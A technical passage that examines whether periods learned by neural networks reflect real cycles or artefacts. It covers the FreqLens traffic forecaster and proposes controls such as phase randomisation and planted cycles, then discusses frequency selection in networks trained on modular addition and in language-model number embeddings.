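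Running more seeds doesn't help identify these waves, because smoothness produces them in every run. Changing the window length is more useful. When the window grows from 96 hourly values to 120, the period of a random walk's eighth component changes from 24 hours to 30, while a real daily cycle stays at 24.

### Harmonics and separate rhythms

The 12-hour part of a daily pattern is one of its harmonics, the waves at whole-number multiples of a cycle's frequency that give it a shape other than a pure sine. Janssen and colleagues found that a square wave described the daily pattern well in PEMS07, a set of traffic data from California. The wave was high for 76 percent of the day and low for the rest. For a wave that switches between two levels and spends a share $D$ of each cycle at the high one, the amplitude of harmonic $k$ is proportional to

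$$\frac{|\sin(\pi k D)|}{k}$$

At $D = 0.76$, the 12-hour wave has 73 percent of the amplitude of the 24-hour wave, and the 8-hour wave has 38 percent. Although traffic in this description rises and falls only once a day, a model built from cosines would need a strong 12-hour component to fit it.

Rush hours are a doubtful explanation for the 24-hour wave. Chen and colleagues place the peaks between 7 and 9 in the morning and between 5 and 7 in the evening. Two equal, narrow peaks at 8:00 and 18:00 contribute about three times as much to the 12-hour wave as to the 24-hour one, because they are nearly 12 hours apart. On these numbers, the quiet nights explain more of the 24-hour wave than the rush hours, which explain more of the 12-hour wave.

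The ratio of two learned periods is a simple test of whether one is a harmonic of the other, because a harmonic's period must equal the main period divided by a whole number. The average Traffic periods, 24.6 and 11.8 hours, have a ratio of 2.08. This is close to 2, but closer to 2.12, the ratio of the two nearest periods in FreqLens's starting grid. The first period is also longer than 24 hours and the second shorter than 12, whereas a daily wave of 24.6 hours would have a harmonic at 12.3. The model apparently fitted two separate waves to a single repeating pattern, and the starting grid may have influenced their spacing.

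Biologists face the same question with genes. *A novel mathematical method for disclosing oscillations in gene transcription* reports periods of 24.37, 12.34 and 8.12 hours in gene activity. The shortest period is a third of the longest, and the middle one is close to half of it, which would be 12.19 hours. Using only the odd-numbered or the even-numbered measurements moved the middle period to 11.90 or 12.58 hours, so the difference from 12.19 is well within the scatter. The paper also reports that the oscillations are approximately orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them point by point and adding up the results gives nearly zero. Orthogonality cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the harmonics of a single cycle are also orthogonal.

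Phase can help distinguish a harmonic from an independent rhythm. A harmonic keeps a fixed phase relation to the main cycle, so its peaks occur at the same hours every day, and it usually grows and shrinks with the main wave. The peaks of an independent 12.3-hour rhythm would drift through the day. A fixed phase does not prove a single cause, however, because two separate activities can both follow the clock.

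Neuroscientists encounter locked harmonics when they look for links between slow and fast brain rhythms. *The Detection of Phase Amplitude Coupling during Sensory Processing* explains that a slow wave shaped like a sawtooth can produce a false link, so the study measured how long each wave took to rise and to fall. The two times are equal in a sine wave. If they clearly differ, some of the faster activity may just reflect the slow wave's shape.

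Weekends add further periods. If the daily swing is smaller on Saturdays and Sundays, its strength varies with a period of 168 hours, and multiplying the two cycles produces waves at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

$$\frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{168} = \frac{1}{21}, \qquad \frac{1}{24} - \frac{1}{168} = \frac{1}{28}$$

Periods of 21 and 28 hours in a traffic model can therefore be genuine, even though they don't appear on lists of known physical cycles. The 15 percent rule would match the 21-hour period to the daily cycle and leave the 28-hour period unmatched.

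### Five controls

Each control changes something that stays fixed when a model is rerun with a new seed. The first and quickest control is to run the whole comparison on untrained models, which takes minutes. A trained model's matches count as evidence that it learned the target only if it does better than the untrained models, either by coming closer to the target or by reaching it from starting frequencies that were further away.

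Next, train the model on data without the cycle. Shuffling the hours at random is the usual way, but it turns the series into white noise and destroys the slow wandering along with the cycle. Phase randomisation keeps more of the original:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the series.
2. Keep the size of every term and replace its angle with a random one, matching positive and negative frequencies so that the result stays real.
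3. Transform back.

The phase-randomised series has the same strength at every frequency as the original. It therefore keeps any daily cycle, so plain phase randomisation is the wrong null for testing whether a daily cycle exists. Researchers can fix this by first lowering the peaks at 24, 12, 8 hours and so on to the level of the frequencies around them. The result is smooth noise with the right overall spectrum and no cycles. If a FreqLens model trained on this noise still learns a 24.6-hour period under five seeds, the period did not come from the traffic data.

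The opposite control is to plant a cycle in the data and check whether the model finds it. Janssen and colleagues did this with noisy artificial signals. Their method recovered planted frequencies of 5.8 and 10.3 as 5.8001 and 10.3001, although both lay between the frequencies on the Fourier list. It was less accurate when a wave of frequency 4 started partway through the record, giving 4.06. They had chosen signals that their library of curves could describe, so the test shows how the method performs under good conditions. On a more complex signal, it found the main components until the signal-to-noise ratio fell below about 2.

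Tests with planted periods also need a chance rate. In the test by Kong and colleagues, the acceptance zones around the three slow waves merge, so almost any frequency between 0.01 and 0.04 counts as a hit. The cosines' starting frequencies were drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.15, so about a fifth of them would be hits before training. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by three, the number of true slow waves, but the model has five cosines. Untrained cosines would therefore score about 0.33 on average, and three cosines near a single true wave would score a perfect 1. A fairer score would require a separate match for each planted wave, within a much smaller tolerance.

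A good test period for FreqLens would be 17.8 hours, which matches no calendar cycle and lies midway between two starting periods, 16.7 and 18.9 hours, about 6 percent from each. A researcher could add a wave of this period to the real traffic data at several strengths and see how strong it must be before a learned period moves to within 1 percent of it. If none does at any strength, that would suggest that the frequencies mostly stay near their starting values. If one does, the 24.6 hours learned from the unaltered data would be more credible but also more puzzling, because a model that can find 17.8 hours accurately should be able to find 24.

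Removing a known cycle from the data also tests whether that cycle produces the learned period. For traffic, subtracting the average for each hour of the week removes the 24-hour wave, its harmonics, and the weekend waves at 21 and 28 hours, because all of these are harmonics of 168 hours. Filtering out only the 24-hour wave would leave the others. The remainder after subtraction has to serve as both the model's input and its forecast target. If the trained model still has a 24-hour component, that component must have another source. The starting frequencies need to be random, because a wave with nothing to fit may stay at 24.3 hours, where FreqLens initialized it.

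The last control is to move the bounds. On Weather, changing the lower frequency limit from $1/(10L)$ to $1/(20L)$ would raise the longest permitted period from 160 hours to 320 without changing the window or the starting grid. If the slowest wave then settled near 168 hours under several seeds, that would be the first real evidence of a weekly cycle. If it went to 320.0 hours in every run, the original period of 160.0 hours was set by the limit.

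## Slow patterns: too little training or too short a window

Slow periods appeared in only some of FreqLens's Traffic runs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to too little training. That is plausible, but other causes would produce the same inconsistency. A learned frequency can get stuck at a local minimum of the loss. A 96-hour window may be too short to determine a weekly period. Another part of the model may already fit the slow variation, leaving little for a slow periodic component to fit.

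### The loss around a single frequency

In the single-cosine example from the first section, the loss is proportional to $1 - R(f)$, the share of the variation that the wave leaves unexplained. The loss has one deep dip at the true frequency, extending about $1/L$ to each side, and much shallower dips beyond it.

Poppel, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can a Trainable Frequency Move?*, worked out where a trainable frequency ends up on this curve. They measured distance in resolution steps of $1/L$. If the wave's amplitude always adjusts to its best value, a wave that starts less than one step from the target moves to the target. A wave that starts further away stops in one of the side dips, which are 1.43, 2.46, 3.47 steps and so on from the target.

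Their experiments used small simulated quantum circuits whose output is a sum of waves. An ordinary model with free frequencies showed the same dependence on the starting point. Of 768 circuit runs that began 1.5 or 1.7 steps from the target, 11 reached it. The learning rate had little effect when all parameters trained together from the start, with 96 percent of the starting configurations having the same outcome at every rate tried over a thirtyfold range.

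The other weights mattered more. Of the waves that started half a step from the target frequency, 73 percent reached it when all the weights trained together from random values, and 99 percent reached it when the amplitudes trained alone first. Without that first stage, about half the waves start out of phase with the target, and their frequencies initially move away from the target's. Two seeds can therefore give different final frequencies from the same starting frequency.

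Audio researchers had encountered this problem earlier. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022) point out in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent* that a longer signal does not solve it. As the signal grows, the ripples shrink, but the main dip also narrows, and the rest of the curve becomes too flat for the gradient to give a useful direction.

They replaced the cosine with the real part of a power of a complex number $z$:

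$$\mathrm{Re}(z^n) = |z|^n \cos(n\,\angle z)$$

The angle $\angle z$ sets the frequency, and the wave fades when the size $|z|$ is below 1. Training can shrink $z$, turn it to a new angle and let it grow again, so it goes around the ripples instead of over them. On mixtures of 2, 8 and 32 waves, this method clearly beat ordinary cosines, whose error barely fell in 100,000 steps. The method did slightly worse as the number of waves grew, apparently because several model waves sometimes combined to match a single real one.

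Most later remedies follow one of two ideas. One is to change the loss so that the dip is wider. *Unsupervised Harmonic Parameter Estimation Using Differentiable DSP and Spectral Optimal Transport* (2023) compares two spectra by how far energy would have to move along the frequency axis, so a small frequency error gives a smaller loss than a large one. *SLASH* (2025), a pitch estimation method, generates a spectrum directly from the pitch and never compares waveforms. *Gradient-based Optimisation of Modulation Effects* (2026) trains a time delay, whose dip extends only about one sample on each side. Giving more weight to low frequencies widens the dip.

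The other idea is to start training closer to the solution. Naik and Kundu (2026), in *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for Sinusoidal Models*, search a grid of frequencies before refining each one, because their loss is convex in the amplitudes but highly non-convex in the frequency. Fannjiang, Li and Liao (2025), in *Optimality of Gradient-MUSIC for Spectral Estimation*, prove that a coarse scan followed by gradient descent finds every frequency if the noise is small and the frequencies are at least eight resolution steps apart. Ahmadi (2026), in *The Phase Is the Gradient*, trained the natural frequencies of coupled oscillators and found that 46 of 100 seeds converged from random starting values, while all 100 converged from starting values derived from the network's structure.

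But local minima are a poor explanation for the missing weekly cycle in FreqLens. With $L = 96$, the main dip around 1/168 extends from below zero frequency to $1/168 + 1/96$, a period of 61 hours. Four of FreqLens's starting waves, with periods of about 96, 85, 75 and 66 hours, are already inside this dip.

### How fast a slow frequency can move

Differentiating the sigmoid formula that turns FreqLens's trainable number $\theta$ into a frequency gives the change in frequency per unit of $\theta$:

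$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{(f - f_{\min})(f_{\max} - f)}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

| Period | Change in frequency per unit of $\theta$ | The same, relative to the frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.0373 | 0.90 |
| 168 hours | 0.0049 | 0.82 |
| 720 hours | 0.0003 | 0.25 |

For the same change in $\theta$, a weekly frequency moves about 7.7 times less than a daily one in absolute terms, but nearly the same amount in relative terms, which are what matter for matching periods. The mapping slows relative movement considerably only near the lower bound, where the monthly cycle lies.

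Which of these figures matters depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves $\theta$ in proportion to its gradient, which already contains the factor $df/d\theta$ by the chain rule, so the factor enters the change in $f$ twice. For the same slope in the loss, the relative change in a weekly period is then about one-eighth of that in a daily one. Chen and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size and so cancels one of the two factors. At their learning rate of 0.005, a full-size Adam step changes a 24-hour period by about 0.45 percent and a 168-hour period by about 0.41 percent.

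At that rate, a wave needs about 130 steps to get from 96 hours to 168 (one week), and about 660 to get to 720. Even three months of training data would provide about 60 steps per epoch, and early stopping cannot end a run before its eleventh epoch, so a wave had more than enough steps to reach one week.

The run with seed 789 confirms this. The wave that ended at 582.6 hours started at 96 hours or less and moved by a fraction of a percent at a time, so it passed through 168 hours but did not stay there. The run had enough time to reach a weekly cycle, so something else kept it from finding one.

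Adam takes full-size steps only while successive gradients agree. If each batch of windows pushes the frequency in a different direction, the pushes largely cancel and the frequency drifts slowly. A slow cycle could therefore converge late because its gradient is weak compared with the noise, but the most likely reason for the weak gradient is that the window is too short.

### What 96 hours can show of a week

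A 96-hour window holds 0.57 of a weekly cycle. The frequencies for periods of 135.6 and 168 hours differ by about a seventh of the resolution $1/L$, and even those for a week and a month differ by less than half of it. The formula for $R(f)$ is inaccurate this close to zero frequency, so the table below uses the exact least-squares fit. It gives the share of a weekly wave's variation that a wave of another period can reproduce when its offset, amplitude and phase are fitted separately to each window. Each share is an average over windows starting at all points of the week.

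| Period of the fitted wave | 96-hour window | 672-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 80% | 0% |
| 120 hours | 96% | 4% |
| 135.6 hours | 99% | under 1% |
| 168 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 240 hours | 99% | 2% |
| 720 hours | 98% | under 1% |

Over four days, a weekly wave is only a gentle bend, which almost any slow wave can be scaled and shifted to fit. The loss falls noticeably as the period increases from 96 to 120 hours, then stays nearly level to a month and beyond. Training therefore tends to lengthen a period that starts at 96 hours, but the loss hardly constrains it to stop at 168. Small influences, such as the diversity penalty or the order of the batches, can then determine where it ends up, so scattered values like 135.6 and 582.6 hours are to be expected.

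FreqLens is a little less flexible than this calculation assumes, because each of its waves keeps the same phase in every window. Two waves with similar periods but different phases can together make up for this.

Even when FreqLens predicts another 96 hours, its learned periods are tested only over the 96-hour input window. FreqLens measures how strongly each wave is present in that window, and a small separate network turns the measurement into the wave's contribution to the forecast. The period affects the forecast only through this measurement, because FreqLens does not continue its cosines into the future.

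Poppel and colleagues tested targets this close to zero frequency. They started a single wave 0.3 or 0.5 steps from its target and varied how much of a cycle the target completed in the window. When the target completed three quarters of a cycle or a full cycle, 88 to 94 percent of waves reached it. With half a cycle, 34 to 56 percent did, and with a quarter of a cycle, none did. The waves with quarter-cycle targets mostly ended between 0.42 and 0.49 of a cycle, far too fast. In a 96-hour window, a weekly pattern is close to the half-cycle case, and a monthly pattern completes only 0.13 of a cycle, less than even the quarter-cycle case. All their runs lasted 7,000 training steps, and they did not extend these particular ones, so slow convergence may explain some of the failures. The narrow range of the quarter-cycle results suggests that those waves, at least, had settled.

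### When many windows help

Whether evidence about long periods can build up across batches, as Chen and colleagues argue, depends on how the model counts time. In FreqLens, $t$ runs from 0 to 95 in every window. A weekly wave in a window that starts at hour $s$ is then

$$\cos\big(2\pi f_0 (s+t) + \varphi_0\big) = \cos\big(2\pi f_0 t + \varphi_s\big), \qquad \varphi_s = \varphi_0 + 2\pi f_0 s$$

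The start time $s$ is absorbed into the phase $\varphi_s$, and the model is not given $s$. It receives four-day pieces with no record of how they fit together. Each piece has a loss curve with a dip about $1/L$ wide, and averaging a thousand of these curves gives a smoother curve with a dip of the same width.

If the model took $s$ as an input and used one phase for the whole record, a wave with the wrong frequency would drift out of step with the data. A wave with a period of 135.6 hours would get a full cycle ahead of a weekly one in 703 hours, about 29 days, and no choice of phase could correct for that. The relevant length would then be the whole record's.

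One continuous record gives a much more precise frequency estimate than separate windows of the same total length. Naik and Kundu prove that, for $n$ consecutive values, the error in an estimated frequency shrinks in proportion to $n^{-3/2}$. Joining seven 96-hour windows into one 28-day record therefore cuts the error by a factor of $7^{3/2}$, or about 18.5, compared with a single window. If the windows have unrelated phases, averaging their seven separate estimates cuts the error only by $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6. The $n^{-3/2}$ rate applies when a record contains many cycles, so these factors are only a rough guide for a slow wave.

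Separate windows are not worthless, then. With a single wave around a known average and no noise at all, three consecutive values would be enough, because they satisfy

$$x_{t+1} + x_{t-1} = 2\cos(2\pi f)\,x_t$$

The factor $2\cos(2\pi f)$ is 1.9986 for a period of 168 hours and 1.9979 for 135.6 hours. A model would have to distinguish these two values despite the noise, shifting average and large daily cycle in real traffic.

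When a model uses absolute time over a year of hourly data, the dip in the loss around a weekly frequency covers only periods from about 165 to 171 hours. A wave that starts outside this range will probably stop at a local minimum, so the model needs a coarse search first, as in the methods of Fannjiang and colleagues or Naik and Kundu.

### Ordinary networks fit slow variation first

The idea that slow patterns take longer to learn also conflicts with spectral bias, the well-known tendency of ordinary neural networks to fit the slow variation in a function before the fast variation. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by Rahaman and colleagues (2019). They trained networks on a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and the networks fitted the lower frequencies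 first, regardless of the amplitudes.

According to *Spectral methods* (2026), they also found that low frequencies were more robust to perturbations of the trained weights. High-frequency variation can stay unlearned for a very long time. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the error at high frequencies often remains substantial after the overall loss has levelled off.

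There is a partial theory of why. In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026), a model that is linear in its parameters learns a single wave by gradient descent. The part of the learnable error that remains after $t$ steps is an average of terms

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $\lambda$ is the speed at which the model learns one pattern. A wave made up mostly of patterns with small $\lambda$ takes long to learn, and high frequencies usually fall into this group.

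The bias seems to hold for forecasting models too, though the evidence is weaker. In *FreIE*, Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) compared ten forecasters on a series of electricity-transformer temperatures and reported the bias in all of them except TimesNet. The error increases from low to middle to high frequencies in eight of the ten; the other exception is FreTS, whose error is smallest in the middle band. These are errors after training, and a model can end with a larger error at high frequencies without having learned them later. DLinear, which has no activation functions, follows the same pattern, so activation functions can't be the only source of the bias, though they affect its strength.

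This does not directly contradict Chen and colleagues, because spectral bias concerns the output of a network with ordinary weights, and a trainable frequency is a different kind of parameter, with the loss curve described above. But FreqLens contains both kinds of parameter, and if the ordinary network in its residual path has the usual bias, that network will fit the slow variation early.

That would leave little for the slow waves to fit. In the circuits that Poppel and colleagues trained, the gradient on a frequency is proportional to the remaining error. When two waves started close to the same target frequency, they often fit it together, and the fit was good although neither wave reached the target. Tripling the training moved such waves closer but raised the share that reached the target by at most 8 percentage points. A slow wave in FreqLens could stall in the same way if the residual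 path fits part of the same pattern.

### Telling the explanations apart

Five checks distinguish between these possibilities. Each needs several seeds. The first is worth doing in any case because the others rely on its plots.

1. Save every frequency at regular intervals and plot the periods on a log scale against the training step. The learning rate belongs on the same plot. Chen and colleagues lower theirs gradually along a cosine curve, so frequencies flatten out towards the end of a full-length run whether or not they have converged.
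2. Train three to ten times longer, with the learning rate held constant and early stopping switched off. Hayes and colleagues saw their model pick up waves one at a time, with a plateau in the error between one and the next, and a rule that stops training at a plateau could end a run before it reaches the slow cycle.
3. Lengthen the window to 672 hours, or four weeks, while keeping the starting periods and the bounds as they were. FreqLens normally derives both from $L$. At 672 hours its grid would include starting periods of about 150 and 181 hours, both within 15 percent of a week, and a weekly match would then prove little.
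4. Start one wave below the target and, in other runs, one above it, for example at 140 and 210 hours. Both lie inside the main dip for either window length.
5. Move the lower frequency limit, as in the control for the Weather data.

A slow wave would respond as follows:

| Check | Too little training | Local minimum | Window too short | Drift towards the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot over training | still moving steadily towards the target at the end | flat early, at a few separate values | slow wandering, or flat at scattered values | moving past the target towards longer periods |
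| Longer training | runs meet at one period | no change | scatter remains | period reaches the limit |
| Longer window | no great change | stalls become more common | runs agree on the period | drift continues |
| Starts above and below | both move towards the target | each stays near its start | both stop within a wide range around the target | both end above the target |
| New bound | no change | no change | little change | final period follows the bound |

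The fourth check has a precedent in networks that control simulated robots. *Frequency and Generalisation of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) started its learned waves at several frequency scales on three tasks. The waves converged to similar frequencies unless their initial frequencies were too high.

The four columns don't cover the case where the residual path has already fit the slow pattern, so the model doesn't need a slow wave for it. This would look like the short-window case in the first two rows, but a longer window might not help. Training some models without the residual path, or switching it on only after the frequencies have settled, would show whether the path makes a difference.

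Another test uses less compute because it needs no long runs. It involves fixing one wave at a series of periods, say every 10 hours from 100 to 300, training the rest of the model each time, and plotting the error on held-out data against the period. If the error is lowest near 168 hours by more than it varies between seeds, the data and window determine the period, and a run that ended elsewhere had not finished training or was stuck. If the curve is flat from 120 hours upwards, the data and window don't determine the period within that range, so any agreement between runs, however long they train, will have some other cause.

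We could already learn a good deal from the final frequencies of the existing Traffic runs. The results table includes matches up to about 20 percent away, so the three runs without a slow entry presumably have no waves with periods between 134 and 202 hours or between 576 and 864 hours. If their slowest waves ended below 134 hours, they could still have been moving toward a week, as Chen and colleagues suppose, but if they ended above 202 hours, they had already passed it.

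When a run has not converged, its slow period should be counted as undecided. The report should give the period's last value, how fast and in which direction it was moving over the final part of training, and the learning rate at that point. The run should also stay in the total, since leaving out unfinished runs makes a cycle look more stable than it is. The reappearance rate is therefore a range. If two of five runs found the cycle, one settled elsewhere and two were still moving, the rate is between 2 in 5 and 4 in 5.

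A converged run can also fail to determine the period if the error curve is flat over a wide range of periods. The result to report is then that range. For a weekly wave seen through 96-hour windows, it might be "longer than about 120 hours".

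## When the kind of pattern returns but its frequencies do not

Whether a network passes a seed-stability test can depend on what the researcher counts as the same result. The clearest case is modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Small networks trained on this task learn waves and answer correctly under every seed, but the frequencies of the waves change from seed to seed.

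### Adding numbers as angles

Modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. A network can do this sum by turning numbers into angles. If the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The angles for 5 and 4 are then about 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. They add up to about 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps past 0.

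The numbers may also go round the circle more than once. At frequency $k$, each number sits $k$ steps past the previous one, so the full list of $P$ numbers makes $k$ turns. Researchers on this task call the whole number $k$ the frequency, although the frequency in repetitions per step is $k/P$. Frequencies $k$ and $P-k$ give the same cosine, so there are three distinct frequencies modulo 7 and 56 modulo 113.

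To pick an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ is the correct sum:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{P}\right)$$

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Frequencies used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
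| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | −0.28 | 2.00 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but with a lead of only 0.38. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60 whether that frequency is 2 or 3, although the runners-up differ.

The frequencies can differ between seeds because the task has a symmetry. In addition modulo 7, multiplying every number by 3 turns each correct sum into another correct sum. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6. If the multiplied numbers are used as new labels, a wave with frequency 1 in the new labels has frequency 3 in the old ones. When the modulus is prime, some multiplier turns any frequency into any other, so the complete addition table favors no frequency. Road traffic has no such symmetry. Multiplying the hours of the day by 5, modulo 24, would move 7:00, 8:00 and 9:00 to 11:00, 16:00 and 21:00, splitting up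 the morning rush hour.

### Five seeds and five sets of frequencies

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how their small transformer adds modulo 113. They had trained it on 30 percent of all pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Its calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into cosines and sines at a few "key frequencies".
2. The middle layers multiply and combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
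3. The output weights turn the result back by the angle of each candidate $c$, which gives the cosine in the score above.
4. The network adds the scores from all key frequencies.

The main run used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and these five waves explained 95 percent of the variation in its output scores. The network needs several frequencies because a single wave gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

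Four more runs with new seeds also had weights that were sparse in the Fourier basis, at other frequencies. Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the output scores of each network:

| Seed | Key frequencies | Loss, intact | Loss without the key frequencies | Loss with only the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 0.00000021 | 6.5 | 0.00000006 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 0.00000021 | 11 | 0.00000006 |
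| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 0.00000021 | 6.7 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 0.00000023 | 6.8 | 0.00000006 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7. Removing the key frequencies left these networks with a higher loss than that, while removing everything else improved their performance.

The five runs have 20 key frequencies in total, with 17 distinct values. Three values (31, 42 and 52) each occur in two runs. If every run had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect 2.8 such coincidences, so the runs agree on individual frequencies about as often as chance would predict.

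These components can be important despite their low reappearance rates. Here, frequency 14 has no match in any of the other four runs, yet the main network depends on it. By contrast, in the language-model autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the features that did not reappear contributed little to the reconstruction.

These networks first memorise the training pairs and only much later get the test pairs right, a delay known as grokking. All five had finished memorising after about 1,400 passes through the data, but they generalised at different times. Comparing partly trained networks at the same step could therefore show waves under one seed and memorised answers under another.

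Even the kind of pattern depends on the training method. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the same algorithm in every network that generalised when trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, networks could still solve the task, but their embeddings were no longer sparse in the Fourier basis. These embeddings had Gini coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks with weight decay. The coefficient rises towards 1 as the strength is concentrated in fewer frequencies.

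The order of the training examples can also decide the frequencies. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports networks trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973 with the examples in a fixed order. Under one random order, the strongest frequency in the embedding settled by the seventh pass at 2,205, which was initially the strongest frequency in the random order itself. A seed test that changed the starting weights but kept this order could find stable frequencies that came from the order. Nanda and colleagues avoided the problem because their network processed the whole training set at every step.

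### How a neuron settles on one frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from in a simpler network. It has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no trainable embedding, and it learns the complete addition table modulo 23. After training, the weights into each neuron form a cosine across the 23 numbers, and so do the weights out of it, at the same frequency:

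$$\text{in}(j) = \alpha\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{23} + \phi\right), \qquad \text{out}(j) = \beta\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{23} + \psi\right)$$

At the start, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 distinct frequencies, each with its own magnitudes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and phases $\phi$ and $\psi$. What matters about the phases is how far $\psi$ is from twice $\phi$. Multiplying the waves for the two inputs, each with phase $\phi$, produces a wave in their sum with phase $2\phi$. The outgoing wave has to line up with that one to raise the score of the right answer. He and colleagues call the difference $D = 2\phi - \psi$ the misalignment. Early in training, each frequency in a neuron follows three equations, in which $p$ is the modulus:

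$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

No other frequency appears in these equations, so each of the 11 evolves independently. A well-aligned frequency, with $\cos D$ near 1, grows immediately, while one with $D$ beyond 90 degrees shrinks until its phases have turned enough to bring $D$ below 90. If two frequencies start at the same size, one misaligned by 10 degrees and the other by 60, the first initially grows about twice as fast. Its relative growth rate also rises with its size, so its lead widens until it accounts for nearly all of the neuron's weights.

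He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting magnitude and alignment. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. The proof covers small starting weights and neurons that square their input. The experiments used the more common ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero. In those neurons, small traces of the winning frequency's multiples remain.

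A new seed gives each neuron a new random initialization, so the same neuron usually ends up with a different frequency. Because the task is symmetric across frequencies, each frequency should appear in about one neuron in 11, and a given neuron should have the same frequency in two runs about 9 percent of the time.

The network as a whole looks perfectly stable because it is wide enough to include all 11 frequencies under every seed, much as FreqLens's 32 starting frequencies include a match for almost any period. With 512 independent draws, each frequency gets about 47 neurons, and the probability that any frequency is missing is below one in $10^{20}$. A network of 20 neurons would miss one or two frequencies on average, and the missing ones would vary by seed. Comparing the number of neurons at each frequency across seeds would be more informative. If one frequency had 100 neurons under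 every seed, something other than chance would have to explain it.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread over all frequencies in networks trained on a generalised version of the task. Transformers like the one Nanda and colleagues used keep only a handful. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced this difference to the architecture. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a few, though they do not know why.

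He and colleagues also built networks by hand from chosen frequencies, always with 128 neurons. With one frequency, the loss averaged 1.64 across the 11 possible choices, with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so the choice hardly mattered. The average loss fell to 0.60 with two frequencies, 0.03 with four, and practically zero with all 11.

### Peaks that every language model shares

For numbers in ordinary text, the same frequencies do return. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they tried. They then asked whether a model with a peak at period 10 also separates numbers by their last digit.

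To test this, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates groups with flat boundaries, to read the remainder of a number from its embedding. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing among $T$ remainders:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Kappa is 0 at chance and 100 percent when every answer is right. Fu and colleagues trained several models of up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For remainders modulo 10, a transformer reached a kappa of 85 percent, and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, reached 78 percent. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

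They prove that this combination is possible. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power of the embeddings at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$. The theorem has two parts:

1. If $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can read the remainder modulo $T$ better than chance.
2. However large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings with at least that much power from which no linear classifier can read the remainder more than slightly better than chance.

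The first part follows because $\Phi_T$ is proportional to the spread of the average embeddings of the $T$ remainder groups, so all the averages coincide when $\Phi_T = 0$. The statement is slightly too strong as worded. If three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three odd numbers lie at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0 and $\Phi_2 = 0$, but a cut at 0 still sorts four of the six correctly. The statement does hold for logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit ignores the input when the groups have equal averages.

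For the second part, they place each number $n$ at a single point on a line:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor$$

For the numbers 0 to 999 with $T = 10$ and $A = 1$, setting $B = 0$ makes the position equal to the last digit, so a linear classifier can identify it perfectly. If $B = 100$, the number 37 is at position 307 and 47 is at 407, and the last digit cycles repeatedly from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy cannot exceed 10.9 percent. The power $\Phi_{10}$ is the same in both cases because the second term adds the same amount to the average of every group.

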